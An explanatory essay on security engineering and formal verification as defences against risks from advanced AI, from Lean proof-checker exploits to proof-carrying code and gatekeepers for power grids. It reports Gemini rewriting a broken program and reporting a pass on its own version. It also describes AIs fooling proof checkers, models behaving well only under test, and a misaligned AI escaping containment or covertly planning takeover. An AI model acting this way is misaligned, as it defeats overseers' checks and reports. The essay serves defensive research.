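# Security engineering as a way to reduce risks from advanced AI

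## What security engineering is and where AI risk comes into it

Security engineering is the design and building of systems that keep working as intended when someone is trying to break them. Most other engineering deals with forces that aren't aimed at a system's weak points, such as wind and traffic on a bridge. A bank's payment software also has to withstand people who search for its weaknesses.

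Security engineering developed to defend against human attackers. Some researchers and funders now think it is also relevant to the risks from advanced AI, because AI can help people break into computers and an AI system may itself be the intruder. They want software, hardware and institutions that are hard to break into, with a proof of this where possible.

### Flaws and attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something it should not. An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes one in Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. When a Lean program requested memory, Lean's runtime (the supporting code under every Lean program) added 24 bytes of bookkeeping to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum exceeded that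 limit and wrapped around to about 23. The program could then write far more data than the allocated space could hold.

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. In this case, a 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header was enough. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, such as the correction to the memory routine that was pending in Lean's code repository soon after the post appeared. Vulnerabilities can also exist outside code. *Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists more than a dozen definitions. Most of them include procedures and internal controls, so a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for anyone who phones would count.

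A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The overflow in Lean's runtime was a memory-safety bug. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts such bugs at 70% of all security vulnerabilities.

Fuzzing, which found the Lean bug, means running a program on many semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. The blogger gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a compression library called lean-zip and standard testing tools. Sixteen fuzzers then ran the library almost 106 million times in about 19 hours.

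A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what needs protecting. For lean-zip, the attacker might be a stranger who wants to run code on the user's machine and can send the user any file, but has no other access. The threat model determines which flaws matter. If people only opened archives they had made themselves, the 156-byte file would pose little risk.

### Proving that a sorting function sorts

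A program can run a hundred million times without crashing and still not have been tested on most of its possible inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the proof covers. Sorting a list of numbers is a common teaching example. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, works through it in Rocq, a proof language formerly called Coq.

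The specification is the exact statement of what the program must do. An obvious first attempt is "the output is in order", meaning that no item is larger than the one after it. Unfortunately a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Adding that the output must be as long as the input does not rescue it, since a program could then answer every three-item list with [0, 0, 0]. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each as many times as before. (Without the counting, a program could turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2].) Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. So a function f is a correct sorting function if, for every list L:

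- f(L) is in order, and
- f(L) is a permutation of L.

Insertion sort leaves an empty list unchanged. For any other list, it sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and inserts that item just before the first sorted item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Given [3, 1, 2], it sorts [1, 2] and then puts 3 at the end.

The proof has the same structure as the program. It first shows that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves the list in order, because everything the item passes is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. It then uses induction on the length of the list. An empty list is in order. If the program correctly orders every list of n items, it also orders every list of n + 1 items, because it sorts n of them and inserts the remaining one, which keeps the list in order. The program therefore orders lists of every length. A second induction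 shows that insertion never loses or duplicates an item, so the output is a permutation of the input. The proof covers infinitely many lists, which testing cannot do.

Proofs about real programs can run to thousands of steps, and people make mistakes when checking them, so a program called a proof checker does it instead. In Lean, the proof checker is a small program called the kernel, which "does nothing other than check proof terms". Since the kernel checks every step, it should not matter whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI wrote the proof.

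No checker can establish that the specification was the right one. The requirement begins as an informal idea, and Software Foundations says that nobody can prove a formal statement matches it. The textbook instead cross-checks its specification of sorting by defining "in order" twice, once in terms of neighbouring items and once in terms of any two positions, and proving the two definitions equivalent. This helps, but it leaves plenty of room for error in anything less familiar than sorting. For example, one of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original, but that theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that left its input unchanged.

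In practice, trying to prove that a program is correct can be more useful than the proof itself, because the attempt can expose bugs. In work published in 2015, de Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues tried to verify TimSort, the default sorting program in Java, Python and Android, which run on billions of devices. They failed because TimSort had a bug. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, stores their lengths in a small table and merges them. The table was large enough only if each length exceeded the sum of the next two, but the program checked this condition for just the last three stretches. The team built an input that passed the check, overran the table and crashed the program. Checking the last four stretches fixed the bug.

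*OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) reports a proof that the repaired version does not have this bug. That is a narrower theorem than the textbook's, and a buyer or regulator can learn little from the word "verified" without knowing the specification behind it.

### What a proof leaves to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to: the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and the hardware. The model of the machine is easy to overlook. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in a binary search, a program that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Jon Bentley had proved the program correct in a well-known textbook, and the bug went unnoticed for two decades. The program found the midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by two, which works when integers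 have no upper limit. But a Java integer can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, so in a list of a billion items or more the sum can overflow and become negative. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

The lean-zip bugs were also outside the proofs. Fuzzing found no memory flaw in the verified application code. The overflow was in the underlying runtime, and a second bug, a crash, was in the unverified code that reads archive headers. *What the Proofs Assume*, on the verified operating-system core seL4, lists what must still be trusted, including the hardware and about 340 lines of assembly code, and rates those assumptions as much more likely to cause problems than the proof checker.

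That ranking is less reassuring when whoever writes the proof wants to cheat. On 25 July 2026, the researcher Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving and tripling numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The proof used a kernel bug that let through any statement, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) then demonstrated a proof of 0 = 1. Lean's developers released a fix on 28 July. According to their release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), an independently written checker called nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar had exploited both at once. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such exploits because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

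Relying on anything beyond the kernel creates more ways for an invalid proof to be accepted. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a disagreement between Lean's compiler and its logic over the result of one text-slicing function. Any theorem, including Fermat's, follows from that contradiction. The kernel itself was sound this time, and anyone who checked Lean's list of assumptions could see that the proof relied on compiled code.

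How much a person must trust therefore depends on the threat model. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from possibly malicious ones, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It says the editor's tick marks are enough for honest proofs in everyday use. For possibly malicious proofs, Lean's developers recommend writing the theorem statement in a trusted environment, building the proof in a sandbox (an environment that isolates running code from the rest of the machine), and checking the result with several independently written kernels. Kumar's double exploit suggests that using several checkers is better than using one but is not a guarantee.

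### Where AI comes in

A decade ago "AI security" mostly meant studying poisoned training data and inputs that fool image classifiers and similar models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term widened as language models, from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, began to write code and act with growing autonomy. The term now also covers protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), containing AI agents (which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools), and using AI to defend other systems.

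Two other approaches aim at some of the same risks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Capability control means limiting what the system can do or who can use it. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its billing program. The salary database would help with the task, but the agent isn't allowed to use it. Alignment research tries to produce an agent that leaves the database alone. Capability control might mean training the model without material on breaking into databases, or offering it only to vetted customers. Security engineering makes the database hard to break into. It changes what surrounds the AI, or what the AI could attack, and leaves the AI's goals as they are.

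A good security control works even if nobody knows the agent's goals, but it enforces only the rules that people have managed to write down. For example, Gekker and colleagues propose a formally verified limit on how much data an agent can send to outside networks. This limit would hold whether or not the agent was well aligned, but it would not distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one of the same length.

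Security work can go into three places: the developer's own systems, the boundary around a running AI, and the rest of the world's software.

An AI developer's main security task is to protect the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The intelligence services of well-resourced states are the hardest attackers to keep out, and Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate their attacks. Theft would also undo much of the developer's capability control, because many safeguards are in the weights and a thief can remove them with relatively little retraining.

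Security engineers working on the boundary around a running AI treat the AI as the attacker, since training may have given it goals nobody intended or a person may have manipulated it. Like an employee, an AI agent starts inside the network with permissions, but it can act on a scale that overwhelms checks designed for employees. The old safeguard of having a second person approve each sensitive action is also weaker when the approver is another AI, because models trained on similar data probably miss the same problems. Work in this area includes limiting agents to narrow, short-lived permissions and building sandboxes that can contain hostile code.

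The rest of the world's software includes browsers, operating systems and the programs that run hospitals and water plants. The attacker could be anyone with a capable AI, or an AI acting on its own, and it makes no difference how careful the AI's developer was. Most of the work is hardening, which means making existing systems harder to break into. Incentives are part of the obstacle here. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that verifying a widely used open-source library would benefit all its users, while the burden would fall mainly on its maintainers.

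Some components matter in all three places. A hypervisor, for example, is a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. It can help keep thieves away from model weights and keep an AI agent out of its developer's network. Cloud providers also use hypervisors to separate a hospital's records from their other customers.

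## Arguments for securing the world's software before AI can exploit it

The case for hardening browsers, hospitals and power grids as a response to AI comes down to five premises:

1. Capable AI finds flaws in software cheaply.
2. People, or AI systems with goals nobody intended, will exploit those flaws.
3. Harm on a large scale often runs through computers.
4. AI can also help to remove the flaws.
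5. The removal can come early enough.

If all five are true, securing the world's software would reduce the risks from advanced AI no matter who builds it or how well they align it.

The first premise is now hard to dispute. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models found a Linux bug that everyone had missed since 2003. A short script prompted the model to read each file, look for an exploitable bug and check that the exploit worked, with a little guidance from experts.

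In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that nobody can now keep powerful hacking AI in benign hands. It is more contested whether a misaligned AI would attack on its own, but a reader who doubts this can still accept the rest of the argument, because human attackers could use AI to exploit the same flaws.

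The third premise is true partly because of cost-cutting. According to a commentary from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), industry put critical functions under digital control because it was efficient, without carefully weighing the trade-offs. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises.

### Why defenders might win

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for funding proposals from a British research agency, argues that attackers have an advantage over defenders because of how people build software today. Security engineers usually say this advantage exists because a defender must close every hole and an attacker needs only one. Someone attacking over a network can only send inputs to code, and succeeds if some input puts the code into a state its designers did not intend. If a specification describes the permitted states, and a proof shows that no input leads outside them,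 then even a cleverer attacker cannot find one that does.

Finding and patching bugs one at a time has no such end point. Ammann argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders must then install the fixes on old systems that can't easily go offline. Attackers can exploit the bugs in the meantime. She may be too pessimistic about patching, though. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, formerly the AI security tech lead at Meta, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly through mass bug-fixing.

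A specification can rule out attacks without listing them, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Suppose a server reports the outdoor temperature, and its specification requires only that every report lie between −90 and 60 degrees. An attacker who could run code of their choosing on the server could make it report 5,000. So a proof that no input ever produces a report outside the range also proves that no input lets an attacker run arbitrary code. The same is true of almost any specification that forbids something.

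A proof rules out only the flaws that violate its specification. Code that let an attacker change 12 degrees to 15 would still satisfy the specification, and code that leaked the server's passwords might too. The proof also has to describe the code as it really runs, which the textbook proof of binary search did not.

ARIA's claim covers only what its call terms "pure cyber", which excludes social engineering (tricking people into giving access), misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers, and physical side channels, such as variations in power use that reveal a secret. The call estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year, attributes 30–40% of that to pure cyber, and concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds annually. This looks generous, because the estimate of total cost relies on what the call describes as a naive projection, and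 because criminals who can no longer exploit code can switch to phishing.

### Who makes the argument and what they want to build

Nora Ammann directs the programme behind the call. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight currently funded cybersecurity projects. Ammann compares the task to fixing the year-2000 bug, where thousands of teams prevented a disaster by doing dull work in advance. She wants verified components that operators can fit to existing infrastructure, such as gateways between a water plant's network and the internet. She also wants verified versions of proof checkers and of software that thousands of other systems depend on.

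Shaowei Lin made a similar case two years earlier in *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), a talk on a roadmap by the organisations Atlas and Topos. Lin argues that formal verification is the most promising way to protect society's systems, and that AI could make it common enough to favour defence. Lin would rather build programs in steps that guarantee correctness than have a language model write them one fragment of text at a time. With Evan Miyazono and a third co-author, Lin later published a design for tools that help people specify, write and verify code.

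Quinn Dougherty is more guarded. An AI researcher once told him that their survival plan relied heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. Dougherty's *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) treats securing this sort of basic software as the main contribution formal methods can make. He expects proofs to be one imperfect layer of defence among several, because a specification can still be wrong about the world. He has also given up on proving things about neural networks themselves, since the best attempt he knows of dealt only with toy models, and proofs about anything close to a state-of-the-art model would take too many resources. This puts him at odds with Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which calls for AI systems that provably meet human requirements.

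Miyazono and Max von Hippel work mostly on the tools that would make all this affordable.

### Attackers, targets and coverage

How much software needs securing depends on who is attacking it.

Criminals mostly don't care whose money they take, so cheaper attacks let them profit from victims who weren't previously worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this to "trailing-edge" organisations, which spend little on security because they assume nobody has much reason to attack them. AI weakens that assumption. It also lets attackers develop exploits sooner, so these organisations will need to fix flaws faster than today's best defenders do. Von Hippel thinks an average teenager with a few hundred dollars will probably be able to pull off large heists eventually. Protection against criminals has to be broad but not complete, because each clinic with secure software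 is one less easy victim, even if some criminals attack another clinic instead.

A state often wants to attack a particular target, such as a rival's power grid, and can spend years trying. Saxe expects states to adapt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, into cyber weapons. The defender may need to secure only a few systems, but has to secure every layer of each. ARIA notes in its call that correct source code can still become vulnerable when a compiler translates it into machine code, and that the processor that runs it can leak secrets.

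A misaligned AI operating outside its developer's control would probably need computing power and money. It might first escape the developer's machines, or its weights might be stolen. Such an AI need not be superintelligent. In *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* (2022), a LessWrong forum debate, one participant describes a prototype, still weaker than a human overall, that breaks out of a test environment before its developers notice the misalignment. Denying such a system any foothold would mean securing nearly every machine on the internet, but preventing a takeover might require less. Dougherty thinks that hardening the power grid beyond what lesser threats would justify paying for could make things meaningfully harder for an escaped model.

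Insecure code written by AI in bulk is a different problem, because anyone who later finds the flaws could exploit them. In *Safeguarded AI*, her thesis for the ARIA programme, Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while checking has not kept pace. Her example is a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If agents add flaws faster than anyone removes them, hardening old software won't catch up, so the checks have to be part of how the code gets written.

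### The weakest target

Darmani, a computer scientist, started the LessWrong debate *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* by asking how much AI risk would fall if programmers had brought the vulnerabilities in important applications to near zero and replaced most old software. A participant called jbash, who had worked in security for about 25 years, replied that hardening has to be close to perfect before it achieves much, because an AI with access to the internet will attack whatever nobody has hardened.

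The arithmetic supports jbash's argument. Suppose there are n targets, each secure with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are secure is pⁿ, so the chance that at least one is insecure is 1 − pⁿ. With 100 targets, each 99% likely to be secure, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance that each target is secure | 100 targets | 1,000 targets | 10,000 targets |
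|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making each target ten times less likely to be open to attack only offsets having ten times as many targets. The internet has billions of devices, and many of them rarely get updates.

Real targets share software, so their flaws aren't independent. If 100 hospitals each had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one. If they all relied on one hypervisor with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, that chance would fall to 1%, but a flaw would expose all 100 at once. The average number of exposed hospitals is one in both cases. Shared software therefore hurts an attacker who needs a single foothold but helps one who wants to shut down every hospital. Shared components are attractive to verify because one proof lowers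 the 1% for everyone who uses them.

Darmani objected that breaking into one application no longer gives an attacker the whole machine. Three independent layers of defense that each stop 90% of attacks let through only one attack in a thousand. According to jbash, however, the layers often depend on the same few mechanisms. Someone who can break the kernel, the core of the operating system, may get past all three at once, in which case one attack in ten gets through.

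A better reply is that some attacks need a particular target. If only one of the 100 systems will do, and the other 99 don't lead to it, the attacker's chance falls from 63% to 1%. Nuclear command is an example. Luisa Rodriguez says in a podcast summary that the bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-targeted strikes, but the digital networks connecting leaders to the weapons are not. An attacker who wants to disable a country's nuclear response can't choose an easier network instead. They can still look for a less secure system with access to the target, though, and jbash expects to find a password in an unprotected file on most real systems. Defenders therefore also have to secure whatever has access to the target.

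Partial hardening can also help a lot by slowing attackers down, even when some system is certain to remain open to attack. An attacker who tries one system after another needs 100 attempts on average if 1% of systems are open, and 1,000 if 0.1% are. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of alerting someone who can shut the attacker down, the attacker gets in before that happens about 34% of the time in the first case and about 5% in the second.

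Detection only helps if somebody can act on the alarm. As jbash points out, intruders can usually try again after being detected, and a fast AI may finish before people react. The participant who described the escaping prototype thought every benefit of cybersecurity is ultimately "buying time for something else", such as work on alignment.

How much secure software would help depends largely on how capable the AI is. One sceptic in the debate argued that nothing will stop a godlike AI, and that an AI too weak to get through ordinary defences probably isn't lethal. Another participant described an AI between these extremes, which is superhuman at coding but clumsy in the physical world. Secure software would take away its main advantage, and it could not quickly learn robotics instead, because physical experiments take time. The argument for securing software is strongest if AI stays in that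 range for a long time.

### Cost and time

In the same debate, a participant roughly estimated that writing all software as verified software would cost trillions of dollars a year, to prevent losses of tens of billions. The world has about 30 million software developers, and verified software took perhaps five to ten times as long to write, even on optimistic assumptions. Both the cost and the loss figures now look doubtful, because AI is making proofs cheaper and ARIA's estimate of the losses is about a hundred times higher.

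However, cheaper proofs won't fix the market's weak incentives for security. Buyers can't easily tell a secure product from one that claims to be secure, and jbash expected a company that took security seriously to need at least twice the time and money of a careless rival, whose product would already be the standard when the secure one came out. Verification might help a little, since a proof is harder to fake than a marketing claim, but most buyers would not understand what the proof covered.

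Whether software must be secured in advance depends on the attacker. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can respond to criminal hacking after it begins, though with some billions of dollars in damage. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover, however, would try not to alert anyone until it was ready. Securing software early is therefore most necessary against such an AI, which is also the threat against which partial hardening is least reliable. Even for ordinary attacks, the time may be short. The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) quotes the Five Eyes agencies' warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.

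### Harm without hacking

Even if all software were perfectly secure, an AI could still do damage in many ways, such as by persuading people. Several participants in the LessWrong debate thought persuasion alone would keep the risk substantial. One of them concluded that much better cybersecurity is necessary but not sufficient for containing an unaligned AI.

An AI could also gain power lawfully. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) compares loopholes in the tax code to vulnerabilities in software, and predicts that AI will be as good at finding loopholes as it is at finding bugs. A company or an AI could grow rich this way without breaking into anything.

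Some biological attacks wouldn't require hacking either. A person could ask an AI how to grow a pathogen and buy the equipment legally. Security would still matter if they had to get past the screening system of a company that makes DNA to order.

These gaps are a reason to treat hardening as one part of resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides the work into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For AI-written phishing emails, that could mean prosecuting offenders, improving spam filters and compensating victims, none of which requires a proof about software.

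### Secure program synthesis and scalable formal oversight

To address flaws in software, von Hippel, Simon Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono want tools that write secure programs on request, as they describe in a series of posts called *Secure Program Synthesis*. Such a tool would produce a program S, a specification φ of what it means for S to be secure, and a proof P that S meets φ, written P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ). For a banking app, φ might say that no sequence of requests lets one customer read another's account. The specification has to refer to what the particular program does, so a general library of security properties is of limited help.

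Mike Dodds and Miyazono coined a broader term, scalable formal oversight, for using formal methods to check the work of an AI that nobody fully trusts. In von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026), the open problems include:

- proof checkers that an AI can't fool (he and Dougherty have spent evenings fuzzing Lean in search of proofs of false statements);
- sandboxes that can hold an agent while formal tools audit what it does;
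- a theory of what an agent can do by combining tools that each look harmless;
- agents that write correct code from the start, instead of drafting and repairing it;
- benchmarks and models specifically for software proofs, for which von Hippel has collected 54,000 tests from public code;
- tools that help people write specifications.

Von Hippel thinks the other problems probably can't be solved in practice without solving the last one. A commenter replied that better tools would only move the difficulty, because no tool can check from the inside whether a specification accurately describes the world, and von Hippel agreed. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) likewise accepts that a person has to check the question, while the proof checker checks the answer.

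That second job takes some vigilance. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, Von Hippel and Dougherty recall giving an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately broken insertion sort and asking it to test the code. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported a pass. An AI could similarly write a proof about a different program from the one it was given, and the checker would accept the proof because it is valid for that other program.

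Several companies are training AI to prove mathematical theorems, and many of them expect to move on to software afterwards. The secure program synthesis group doubts that the skill will transfer fast enough. A mathematical theorem is usually short to state but may need a brilliant idea to prove. The proof of a software theorem tends to have easy steps, such as the inductions for insertion sort, but the theorem's statement can involve an entire codebase. Mathematicians can also draw on a large shared library of definitions, while nearly every theorem about a program is new. Programmers also change their code and specifications all the time and can't wait days for each new proof, whereas a mathematician needs to prove a theorem only once. The group admits the contrast isn't clean, since an AI-completed proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions ran to hundreds of thousands of lines.

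The group also disagrees with the field's usual choice of projects. Researchers like to verify voting systems and cryptography, where it is fairly clear what "correct" means and few outside services are involved. Most of the world's software is more like an office chat program, which has a database, a payment processor and a dozen other connections, and nobody has written down exactly what such a program should never do.

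The research could backfire, because tools that help AI write provably correct code may also make a misaligned AI a better programmer. Von Hippel shares this worry and isn't sure how to weigh it. He tentatively answers that AI will probably become superhuman at programming within two years anyway, and that without a push to improve its skill at formal methods, it might get there before it is any good at them.

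## Proposals to require proof that an AI's actions are safe

Secure program synthesis involves proving properties of software. A more ambitious proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would let an AI act in the physical world only with a checkable proof that its action meets a safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann.

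Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing is even less informative about an AI that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

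### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components:

- A world model m describes what might happen after each action. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI will observe.
- A safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy π (a rule for choosing actions) under a given world model. The number could be the probability that the policy gets somebody hurt.
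- A verifier calculates ψ(π, m) or puts limits on it, ideally with a proof that a small checker can confirm.

An AI system qualifies if the result lies within a permitted range, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some outcomes have no known probability. A grid operator can use weather records to estimate how often the wind drops suddenly, but no such records exist for how households will respond to a new kind of electricity tariff. The model can then include every response that seems possible, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

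Specifications about people also need a definition of harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. What counts as harm then depends on the default. If the default is an uninterrupted power supply, every power cut is a harm, but if it is the grid's present record, a few power cuts are normal.

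The word "guaranteed" covers a wide range of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where users know how much they have left unchecked. Either a proof that failure is impossible or a reliable upper limit on its probability would qualify.

### Checking one command to a power grid

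Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme proposed a "gatekeeper", which ARIA describes as an AI system that works to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Power grids were among the suggested uses, although ARIA has since shifted its focus towards tools and cybersecurity. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of an Oxford project, Britain will need to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and AI could do this, but the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting it.

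Suppose an AI agent that runs a regional grid wants to shut down a gas-fired plant for half an hour because wind and batteries can meet demand more cheaply. The command goes to the gatekeeper first. Under the specification, which follows a sample in ARIA's thesis, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

The world model covers demand, power lines, weather and equipment failures. Suppose it includes only two ways for the shutdown to end in a harmful blackout. A major power line could fail, with a probability of at most 3 in 100,000, or the wind could drop further than the batteries can cover, with a probability between 1 and 5 in 100,000, depending on which weather model is right. The chance that at least one of these happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the risk is at most 8 in 100,000. This is below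 the limit of 10 in 100,000, so the gatekeeper allows the command. If the upper figure for the wind had been 9 in 100,000, the bound would have been 12 in 100,000 and the gatekeeper would have refused the command, even though the true risk might have been 4 in 100,000 or less.

A real proof would be far longer, and another AI could search for it. People would still have to audit the world model and the specification.

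Refusing a command is not always safe, because a grid needs constant control. One version of the gatekeeper therefore adds a simple backup controller that isn't designed to save money. Before allowing each command, the gatekeeper requires a proof that the backup could very likely return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once. The backup can very likely make the grid safe from there, because the gatekeeper required a proof of this at the previous step. The argument is an induction, like the proof about insertion sort.

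These proofs depend on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification with a proof for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a year of half-hour steps, n is 17,520, and this lower bound is only about 17% if ε is 1 in 10,000, but about 98% if ε is 1 in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the model is wrong and verifying the system for a limited period at a time. But shorter periods help only if someone corrects the model in between, and ε is hard to estimate for situations that have never arisen.

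Dalrymple also hoped that rival powers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified model, ARIA would need to show that this period of restricted use could last less than 15 years and still yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

### Machines that run only with a proof

A gatekeeper helps only if the AI's operator installs one, and a terrorist who downloads a model won't do so. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to put the check into hardware that everyone has to use. Their example is a group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads it with drones. In their plan, data-centre chips would run only programs that come with a safety proof, DNA synthesisers would make only sequences that come with one, and drones would not take off without one.

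The proposed checking device, called a provable contract, is secure hardware that compares a request with a formal specification before the machine acts. Some rules would be simple, such as one that stops a chip from working after a set date or outside a set region. A chip could also need a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could shut it down by withholding them.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful AI systems running on this hardware will not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify easily. They would use a network to discover a method and then convert the method into ordinary code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network's method into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code correctly adds any numbers, including ones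 outside the training data. Tegmark also proposes making artificial general intelligence (AGI) illegal unless it comes with a quantitative safety bound, much as drug companies need one for their products.

*Provably safe systems* describes such systems in its subtitle as "the only path to controllable AGI". It argues that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. The logic is sound for a formal description of the computer, but the only proof might be a check of every state, which could take longer than the age of the universe. A system may therefore be safe even if people have no proof that it is. If it does have a flaw, the AI may also be unable to find it in any feasible amount of time.

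### Proof-carrying code

Both proposals build on proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro credit to George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis. Suppose a phone can run small programs from strangers, as long as they never read outside their own memory:

1. The phone's maker publishes this rule.
2. A stranger writes a program and a proof that it obeys the rule, and sends both.
3. The phone works out, from the program it has received, exactly what statement needs a proof.
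4. A proof checker on the phone tests whether the stranger's proof establishes that statement. If it does, the program runs.

The phone's owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or know how they found the proof. The phone works out what must be proved from the program itself, so it would also reject a proof about a different program, which is a trick a dishonest AI might try. If someone alters the program before it reaches the phone, either the proof fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

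This divides the work sensibly, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker written in just 300 lines of Python. They expect AI to speed up the search by splitting proofs into parts. A proof that requires 40 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, versions to try. Splitting it into two independent halves of 20 choices each reduces that to about two million.

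Early uses of proof-carrying code dealt with properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro would use the same procedure to show that a drone flight is safe. The checker would work equally well, but someone would first have to define a safe flight precisely enough for a proof.

### Physics, biology and people

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a proof about a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

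Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down, so that a regulator can challenge them. They also argue that an AI can only carry out complicated and dangerous plans if accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weaker, because the AI's model might exist only as billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The defender's model also has to cover every plan, while an attacker's only has to be good enough for one plan to work.

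Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require a proof that a sequence is safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would verify that a sequence's risk stays below a conservative bound. But Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

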